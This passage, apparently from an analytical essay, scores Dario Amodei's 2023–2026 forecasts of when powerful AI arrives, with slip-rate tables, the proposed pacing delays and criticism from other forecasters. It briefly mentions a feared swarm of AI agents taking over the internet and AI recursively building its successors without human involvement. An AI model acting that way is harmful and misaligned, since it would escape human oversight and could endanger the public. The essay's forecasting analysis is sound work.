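Anadolu also drops the distinction in its opening sentence, reporting only that he had failed to grasp the speed of AI's development. If he had meant that, he would probably have brought his dates forward, and he doesn't seem to have done so. The two remarks are also seven months apart, so he could have been right in February that progress was on schedule and right in September that it had sped up.

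He told CBS that the speed was no reason to panic or shut everything down that day. According to Anadolu, he wanted companies to agree on safety standards and some rules for how quickly they release AI, and he thought this would work only if governments were involved. In the longer interview for CBS's *Sunday Morning*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

### No new year for powerful AI

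Amodei seems not to have given a new date for powerful AI between July and early December 2026, though he gives so many interviews that it is hard to be certain. His second essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out at the end of November and had much the same tone as the first. He wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain". He called the period "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests that he thought the dangerous models were close, but he didn't say how close.

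Instead of a year for powerful AI, the essays contain dates for other things.

| Essay | Wording | What it refers to | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | "in 6–12 months" | A swarm of agents able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| September | "an extra year or two" | Time gained before "critical levels of capability" | None, because he gave no starting point |
| September | "in the next 5–10 years" | Cures for most major diseases | September 2031 to September 2036 |
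| November | "in the near future" | AI that builds its own successors with no human involvement | None |
| November | "perhaps 60 to 90 days" | A wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one | None, because it is a length of time |

Only the first and third rows can be checked against a calendar, and both depend on "could".

The claim about the swarm has the nearest date of any in the two essays. Amodei introduced it as "my worry", and it is about what AI could do, not whether an attack will happen. It also assumes that the agents would behave no better than the ones in the incident. So, as with his 2023 forecast about biology, a year without such an attack wouldn't show that he was wrong. Evaluators could test the capability by instructing a swarm to spread in a sealed network and measuring how far it gets.

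The press treated this claim as the main news. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, compared it with a remark by Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in protest. Coxon expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. The periods match, but the claims have little else in common. Coxon's "expect" is a stronger verb than Amodei's, but nobody can measure whether AI has become "quite scary", whereas the event Amodei described would be obvious. The headline of Ma's article said they agreed that "something terrifying could happen in a matter of months", which keeps the "could" but replaces both thresholds with one that neither man had used.

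Ma also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate is mostly about what powerful AI would do, so it is weak evidence about when such AI will arrive. It implies at least a 10% chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist by September 2036, but Amodei had already given a 90% chance of a country of geniuses by February 2036.

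### The claim about curing diseases

In the opening paragraph of his September 2026 essay, among the benefits of AI, Amodei wrote that it could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from the time of writing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI.

If the cures are 5 to 10 years away and take only five years from the arrival of powerful AI, then powerful AI could arrive as late as September 2031 and the cures would still come by September 2036. This is more plausible than assuming that the cures still take the full range of 5 to 10 years from its arrival, which would mean powerful AI arrived in about September 2026. Nothing else in the essay supports that earlier date, and he was still hoping to gain time before models became critically capable.

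He most likely reused a familiar phrase without adjusting its starting point, as he had in January with "1–2 years away". But a reader who takes both essays literally will conclude that the wait for powerful AI is over.

### "Critical levels" and "full RSI"

Amodei did not define "critical levels of capability" where he used the phrase. He could have meant powerful AI, the swarm that could take over the internet, or AI that improves itself without people, and these could arrive years apart. But the phrase implies that models hadn't reached the critical levels by September, and that he expected them to do so soon enough for another year or two to be valuable.

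In November he was more precise about self-improvement, describing it as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, "all without any human intervention and understanding". He called this "full RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and wrote that AI was not yet capable of it but "may be" in the near future.

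This is vaguer than what he had written in January, when he thought AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. By the end of November, the start of that range was two months away. "In the near future" is consistent with that range and with a date several years later. The thresholds may also differ slightly, because full RSI requires a chain of successors and the January claim required only one.

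### Why a date had become harder to give

AI progress had sped up since June, which would bring powerful AI sooner, but there was also now a call to slow development, and doing so would delay it.

In June, Amodei forecast that powerful AI was likely after another year or two of scaling, between June 2027 and June 2028. If progress then doubled in speed, the wait would halve and the window would become December 2026 to June 2027. Adding the extra year or two that he hoped to gain would move it to December 2027 to June 2029. Compared with the June forecast, the middle of the window would move from December 2027 to September 2028, and its length would grow from one year to a year and a half.

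Amodei didn't publish a calculation like this, and the inputs are rough. His June forecast may already have allowed for some of the acceleration, and the doubling applies to one company. But the calculation shows how someone could believe AI was advancing drastically faster and still not have an earlier date to announce. The result also depends heavily on whether the slowdown happens, which he could influence but not predict with much confidence.

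### The wording of the October prospectus

A company selling shares also has a legal reason to avoid giving dates. American law protects many companies from lawsuits over their forecasts if they add proper warnings, but that protection doesn't cover an initial public offering, so Anthropic didn't have it when it filed its prospectus on 26 October.

In the risk section of its prospectus, Nolan reports, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is as serious as anything in the September essay, but it doesn't include a specific disaster with a period of 6 to 12 months and a rough cost, as the essay did. The broad wording protects the company. If Anthropic had written that the danger would become acute by September 2027, an investor could later complain that the company had been wrong, or that it had known and carried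 on.

Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company wanted credit for its mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. His ten main takeaways from the filing don't include a date for powerful AI. He follows such forecasts closely, so he would probably have noticed one.

According to the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic's share sale would begin "as soon as practicable after this registration statement becomes effective". This language is standard and reflects lawyers' preference for giving a condition instead of a date. Amodei's June forecast of powerful AI was also conditional, in this case on continued scaling, but he added a timeframe of a year or two.

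Anthropic's spending is better evidence of what it expected. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Given the risk of bankruptcy that Amodei had described in February, he must have been confident by October that revenue would grow a great deal. But he could have expected that growth without expecting powerful AI by any particular year, since revenue had risen 45% in three months without it.

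By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. The company also told investors in its October filing that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build AI, the process Amodei had blamed in September for making progress too fast.

### How far the proposed delays would move the date

Amodei changed his position on slowing AI development, but not on stopping or pausing it. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called the change a reversal, because in January Amodei had considered slowing AI fundamentally impossible. In November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

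The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step lets evaluators check whether a company is keeping its promises, but it does not by itself delay a model. The second step could delay models, though Amodei noted that some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

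In November he made a more specific proposal, under which a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated the effects a day after the essay appeared. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two thresholds. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. The second, which is closer to powerful AI, is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

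| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay to white-collar automation is longer than the wait itself, presumably because the company has to wait again with each new model. Researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during those weeks.

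Lifland describes the uncertainty as high, and his assumptions are generous. He assumes the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while Amodei proposed it only for significantly more capable models. January 2027 is also very soon for a law. If Congress didn't pass it until 2029, the rule would come too late to affect powerful AI that arrived in the period Amodei was predicting in June.

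So the delay from the proposals would be much shorter than "an extra year or two". If the delay is proportional to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about seven months, and a two-year delay would require about fourteen. An agency with the power to lengthen the waiting period could in principle go that far. But a delay of four or five months is closer to the "slight moderation" Amodei considered possible in January than to the time he hoped to gain in September.

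Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks researchers need many more years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes a long enough delay would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rarely mentions such agreements in the November essay. The extra time he wanted in 2026 was about as long as the whole lead over China that he had hoped in April 2025 to gain through export controls.

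### Scoring a forecast whose author wants it delayed

Amodei's dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI, as he specified in 2023. Since September he has been trying to bring about a slowdown, and if one happens, the date powerful AI arrives won't show whether his forecasts were good. Similarly, if an epidemiologist forecasts 100,000 deaths without intervention and then persuades a government to act, a death toll of 20,000 doesn't show whether the forecast was good.

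If powerful AI arrives later than he predicted, there will be at least two possible explanations. He may have been too optimistic about the technology, or the slowdown may have worked. To choose between them, someone has to estimate how long the slowdown delayed powerful AI and subtract that from the arrival date.

Suppose powerful AI arrives in December 2028, six months after the end of the window he gave in June 2026. The accuracy of his forecast would then depend almost entirely on how much of the delay pacing caused, which nobody can observe. If pacing caused five months of delay, the corrected date is July 2028, and he missed by a month. If it caused a year, the corrected date is December 2027, in the middle of his window. If pacing never got beyond voluntary steps and caused only a month, he missed by five months.

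This would be a convenient excuse, although there's no sign that Amodei wanted one. A slowdown could harm his company's business, so calling for one would be a poor way to protect his record as a forecaster. An estimate made in advance by someone else makes the excuse harder to misuse. Lifland's figures work reasonably well for this because he published them before anyone knew the result. As of early December 2026, only the voluntary measures were in effect, and he estimates that they account for about a month of delay. If powerful AI comes a year late and companies have done nothing more, pacing would explain little of the delay.

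A slowdown would make some forecasts harder to score than others. It can only make AI arrive later, so an arrival before a forecast's earliest date would still count fully against that forecast. Amodei's 90% chance of a country of geniuses by February 2036 leaves plenty of room for a delay of a year or two. The Paris statement, Anthropic's most confident forecast, leaves much less room because its limit is 2030. It also has no exception for a slowdown, so if it is read strictly, a successful slowdown of the kind Amodei supports could make it wrong.

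Anthropic also speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei conceded in November that being the leading developer "accelerates the field". Leading lets Anthropic set a better example, but it also gives competitors a leader to catch up with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote more harshly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and induces others to do the same. If he is right, Anthropic caused some of the progress that made Amodei's earlier forecasts look good. A fair correction would have to add back the time this saved as well as subtract the delay from pacing, and nobody seems to have estimated the time saved.

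## Did the dates slide or hold?

Since October 2024, Amodei has given dates for powerful AI, or something close to it, in at least ten essays, interviews and statements. The table lists the main ones. Relative dates, such as "a year or two", are counted from the month he gave them. His August 2023 forecast is in the last row, out of order, because it was for a much less capable system. The list stops in June 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to advance drastically faster, but he gave no new year for powerful AI.

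| Date said | Threshold | Wording | Earliest date | Latest date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026" | January 2026 | None | None |
| November 2024, to Fridman | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027, but probably "some mild delay" | January 2026 | None | None; "not at all confident" |
| January 2025, article with Pottinger | Smarter than Nobel winners in most of science and engineering | "by 2027" | None | December 2026 or December 2027 | "likely" |
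| January 2025, essay on DeepSeek | Smarter than almost everyone at almost everything | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 | December 2027 | "most likely" |
| February 2025, Paris statement | Country of geniuses | "by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | January 2026 | December 2027, with an outer limit of December 2030 | "Possibly"; "almost certainly" for the limit |
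| March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | Nobel level in many fields, plus all remote work | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | March 2027 | March 2029 | 70–80% |
| April 2025, essay | Country of geniuses | "as soon as 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 | None | None |
| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI | "as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 | None | None in numbers |
| February 2026, to Patel | Country of geniuses | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | February 2027 | February 2028 or 2029 | About 50% |
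| February 2026, to Patel | Country of geniuses | "within ten years" | None | February 2036 | 90% |
| June 2026, essay | Powerful AI | "only a year or two longer" | June 2027 | June 2028 | "likely", if the scaling laws hold |
| August 2023, to Patel | Talks like a generally well-educated human | "two or three years" | August 2025 | August 2026 | None; "could" |

In early December 2026, the latest date in each forecast for powerful AI was still in the future. The earliest of these dates could pass on 31 December, but only if "by 2027" in the article with Pottinger meant before 2027 begins. So it is too early to say whether the forecasts were right, but we can measure how far they have moved.

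### From "2026 or 2027" to "a year or two longer"

Calculating a slip rate requires two claims about when the same level of AI will arrive, each with a range of dates. The Paris statement of February 2025 and Amodei's policy essay of June 2026 fit well enough, since both are about the "country of geniuses" and they are 16 months apart. The Paris statement also gives 2030 as a limit, but the June essay has no equivalent, so the calculation uses only "2026 or 2027" from Paris.

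| | February 2025 | June 2026 | Months later | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date | January 2026 | June 2027 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Midpoint | January 2027 | December 2027 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Latest date | End of December 2027 | June 2028 | 5 | 0.3 |

Every date here counts from the start of its month, and the end of December 2027 counts as the start of January 2028. The midpoint moves by 11, the average of the other two distances (17 and 5), as it should.

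The rates differ because the window halved, from 24 months to 12. Its midpoint moved 11 months later, but each end also moved six months closer to the midpoint, so the earliest date moved 17 months later and the latest date moved 5.

The same record can support either answer. The earliest date for powerful AI was 11 months away in February 2025 and 12 months away in June 2026, so people who focus on that date can fairly complain that powerful AI is always a year or two away. Over the same 16 months, the latest date went from 35 months away to 24. It slipped by only five months, so people who treat it as the deadline can fairly say that it roughly held. The two forecast windows overlap from June to December 2027, and if powerful AI arrives then, both forecasts will have been right.

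The midpoint is the best single measure because it doesn't depend on how wide the window is. By that measure the dates slid, but more slowly than time passed, so the wait fell from 23 months to 18. At that rate, the wait would reach zero in spring 2031, a few months after the outer limit in the Paris statement. Two claims are too few to establish a trend, but the projection illustrates what a slip rate of 0.7 means.

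Part of the slip would have happened even if Amodei had never changed his mind. Suppose someone in February 2025 thought powerful AI was equally likely to arrive in any month of 2026 or 2027. By June 2026, five of those months had passed without it, leaving a window from June 2026 to December 2027 with its midpoint in mid-March 2027. The passage of time alone explains 5 of the 17 months by which the earliest date moved, about 2.5 of the 11 months for the midpoint, and none of the 5 months for the latest date. The rest came from a change of view or from loose wording.

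### How much depends on the choice of claims

The result depends heavily on which claims one compares, so the next table repeats the calculation with other starting and ending points. "Late 2026 or early 2027" is the company's wording in its March 2025 web summary, taken here to mean October 2026 to March 2027.

| Starting claim | Ending claim | Months apart | Earliest date | Midpoint | Latest date |
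|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, "2026 or 2027" | June 2026, "a year or two" | 16 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| February 2025, "2026 or 2027" | January 2026, "1–2 years" | 11 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| March 2025, "late 2026 or early 2027" | June 2026, "a year or two" | 15 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| March 2025, "late 2026 or early 2027" | January 2026, "1–2 years" | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| March 2025, two to four years | June 2026, "a year or two" | 15 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

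If the comparison ends in January 2026, the latest date doesn't move; it slipped five months between then and June. But this row makes Amodei look more consistent than the evidence supports, because in January he wrote "as little as" one to two years, which gives no latest date. Only the earliest date can be compared fairly.

The pattern reverses if we start from the company's wording. Its window was only six months wide, so later claims widened it, and the latest date in the window slipped most. The midpoint's rate hardly changes, and is between 0.5 and 0.7 in the first four rows.

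In the last row, by contrast, the dates moved earlier. Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations his range of two to four years four days after Anthropic published its own forecast. By June 2026, the midpoint had moved 11 months later if measured from the company's forecast, but three months earlier if measured from his. Whether the dates appear to have slid therefore depends on which of the two statements is the starting point.

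The slip rate can also depend on a single aside. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years. In the year since Paris, his latest date had moved by one month if the answer was one to two years (a slip rate of 0.1), or by 13 months if it was one to three (a rate of 1.1).

The October 2024 and January 2026 essays are probably the best-matched pair. Amodei wrote both himself, used the same definition of powerful AI and gave only an earliest date in each, and presented the later claim as a repetition of the earlier one. The earliest date moved 12 months, from January 2026 to January 2027, in the 15 months between the essays, which is a slip rate of 0.8.

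### The charge that the dates keep receding

In March 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, published *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*. He quoted Amodei's August 2023 forecast of "two or three years" and wrote that Amodei had since "quietly slipped his predictions back" to 2026 and 2027. He said Elon Musk had been doing the same thing for a decade. He suggested a motive, since a company can raise its valuation by always hinting that AGI is two or three years off. He also blamed interviewers for not asking Amodei about the earlier forecast.

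Marcus said the forecast slipped by a year, which is about right if both forecasts are for the same thing. The midpoint of the 2023 window was February 2026, and the midpoint of "2026 or 2027" is January 2027, 11 months later. The two claims were made 18 months apart, so the forecast slipped by about 0.6 months for each month that passed.

But the forecasts were for different things. Marcus describes the 2023 claim as a prediction of AGI, though the passage he quotes is about a model that seems like a generally well-educated human in an hour of conversation. In an online discussion of Amodei's record, Cody Fenwick argued that the 2023 claim and the Paris statement were "different ideas", so it was reasonable for them to have different timelines. Amodei drew the distinction in the 2023 interview itself, long before he needed it as an excuse, so it isn't very convincing to object that the Paris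 phrase "highly intelligent people" doesn't sound far above well educated. If anything, giving a much harder event a date only 11 months later was a bold forecast.

The charge is stronger without the 2023 claim. Since February 2025 the earliest date has stayed about a year away, and people who keep hearing "a year or two" have some reason to discount it. How much they should discount it depends on what the phrase means. If "could arrive within a year" means a 20% chance, then powerful AI should fail to arrive within the year four times out of five. Ten such years in a row would be much more suspicious, since at 20% a year that would happen only 11% of the time. Amodei has been giving dates for powerful AI for a little over two years, and only one of his earliest arrival dates, January 2026, has passed, so it is too soon to compare his record to a decade of missed dates.

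A forecaster can also be honest while always predicting the same wait. Someone who gives an event a 3% chance of happening each month will always put even odds on it happening within about 23 months, however long they have already waited. This defense doesn't suit Amodei very well, because he argues from a steady trend that should bring models to a certain level at a certain time. If the trend is on course, the date should stay where it is.

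Anthropic gains from predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. That is a reason to check its predictions, but it isn't evidence that they are false. People with no shares to sell have predicted similar dates, as the forecasts at the end of this section show.

Marcus also had a deeper objection, citing a survey by the AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers, in which more than 84% of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough to reach AGI. If they are right, Amodei's dates could keep slipping for a long time, because the trend he relies on would stop before reaching AGI. However, experts have recently underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical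 problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He adds that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this kind of progress, and that Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### The defense that other forecasters did worse

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks readers would have done pretty well if they had expected whatever the leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

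He said he had also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI actually scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. An 11-month slip looks small compared with those errors.

Fortune (2026) defended Amodei more narrowly, calling him "largely accurate in predicting the arrival of certain AI capabilities" but less reliable about AI's effects. His code forecast came true late at Anthropic and not elsewhere, which fits both Fortune's description and Todd's rule.

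If Todd's rule means that predicted events take one to three times as long as forecast, then "a year or two" from June 2026 becomes one to six years, or June 2027 to June 2032. If it means that they arrive up to a year late, the range ends in June 2029. The difference shows how hard it is to apply a lesson from short forecasts to long ones. Todd was also scoring company leaders as a group, largely on benchmarks and revenue. Nobody can score a forecast of powerful AI this way until its date arrives.

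### Whether the forecasts can be wrong

Another complaint is that Amodei hedges so much that nothing could refute him. If powerful AI arrives after 2026, that doesn't contradict "as early as 2026." If the scaling laws stop holding, a missed date doesn't count against a forecast that began "if these scaling laws continue." In his second interview with Patel, he recalled his dates as "2026, maybe 2027" and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, which extends the window to December 2029.

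An earliest date can still be useful. If a forecaster says a flood could reach a town as early as Tuesday, the town is right to prepare, and the warning isn't wrong if Tuesday stays dry. Amodei mostly gives earliest dates when he wants governments to get ready. But because those dates can pass without proving him wrong, he can't claim credit for them either.

The complaint is fair for the essays of October 2024, April 2025 and January 2026, but not for everything in the table. Amodei's 70–80% for March 2029, his even odds for early 2028 or 2029 and his 90% for February 2036 all have a probability and a latest date. He gave all of these probabilities aloud, and none of the essays includes one.

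Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went further than complaining and wrote a test himself. In November 2025 he took Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" and listed three things that powerful AI ought to be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote scientific research of almost any single company or laboratory, in most fields
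- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI was obviously incapable of any of these by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". He put the chance of success at about 6%. He gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wished they were more precise and included intermediate steps that people could check sooner.

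Anthropic's wording left its confidence unclear, so Greenblatt assumed it gave its prediction a 50% chance of coming true. Greenblatt himself gave it 6%. On those numbers, a miss would be only modest evidence for his view, multiplying the odds in his favor by about 1.9, while a hit would multiply the odds in Anthropic's favor by more than eight. He agreed that one miss at 50% shouldn't change anyone's mind very much, but he thought it very important that Anthropic admit it.

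Anthropic had published few intermediate steps, so Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 to what would have to happen first. AI would need to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, and automate their work almost entirely by December. He himself expected AI to make them about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026.

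AI progressed faster than Greenblatt expected. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. That is the researchers' own estimate of their output, not Greenblatt's measure of speed. METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability offers a more objective comparison. The trend Greenblatt used projected that this would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and according to Todd, AI reached that level in April.

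Greenblatt wrote that even if AI fully automated engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026, powerful AI by "early 2027" would still be less likely than not. He argued that AI might beat good engineers long before it beat the best ones, that the last few missing skills could be slow to add, and that other kinds of work might take years more. He also said in advance that if the fast timeline was on track in June 2026, he would put the chance of powerful AI at 15% by early 2027, 25% by the middle of 2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. Those figures imply only about a 10% chance that it would arrive within the range Amodei gave in June 2026, and a 75% chance that it would come later.

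### A forecaster who publishes the whole distribution

The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single window, and its dates have moved more than Amodei's. *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025, has AI able to replace the best programmers by about March 2027. By the turn of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had put even odds on a similar milestone by late 2029. Part of that gap was there from the start, because the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, which reached the milestone before their even-odds date.

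Then the dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's even-odds date moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, well over a year earlier in about three months, for a slip rate of roughly −5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a slight further shortening, with Kokotajlo giving a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

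The main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was responsible for a speedup of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Because they had published the model, readers could see how far off it was. Amodei may have foreseen the acceleration better than they did, but this can't be checked, because he had told the Davos panel in January only that "something fast is going to happen", without giving a number.

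In February 2026 the *AI 2027* project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable developments had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised this to about 75%. At a 65% pace, ten months of real time cover six and a half months of the scenario, so everything still to come moves back by three and a half months, a slip rate of 0.35. At 75% the rate is 0.25. Both are well below the 0.7 for the midpoint of Amodei's window, so his stated dates slid faster than the scenario fell behind. The comparison is loose, because the scenario's rates come from measurements and his comes from a few words in an essay.

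Even so, the two sets of forecasts are now close. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That description is close to the definition of powerful AI, and the period ends when Amodei's "2026 or 2027" does. His statement in Paris that those years were possible fits that range, and his phrase from a few weeks earlier, "most likely", could still turn out to be right.

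Not everyone has moved so far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of even the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the November updates were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months. If he is right, forecasters who publish every number can still react more slowly than those who only describe a trend.

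Mowshowitz warns that with exponential growth, a small change in acceleration can move a date a long way. For example, the project's own methods use much the same evidence but give dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. That spread of about 16 months is larger than the 11-month shift in Amodei's midpoint between Paris and June 2026.
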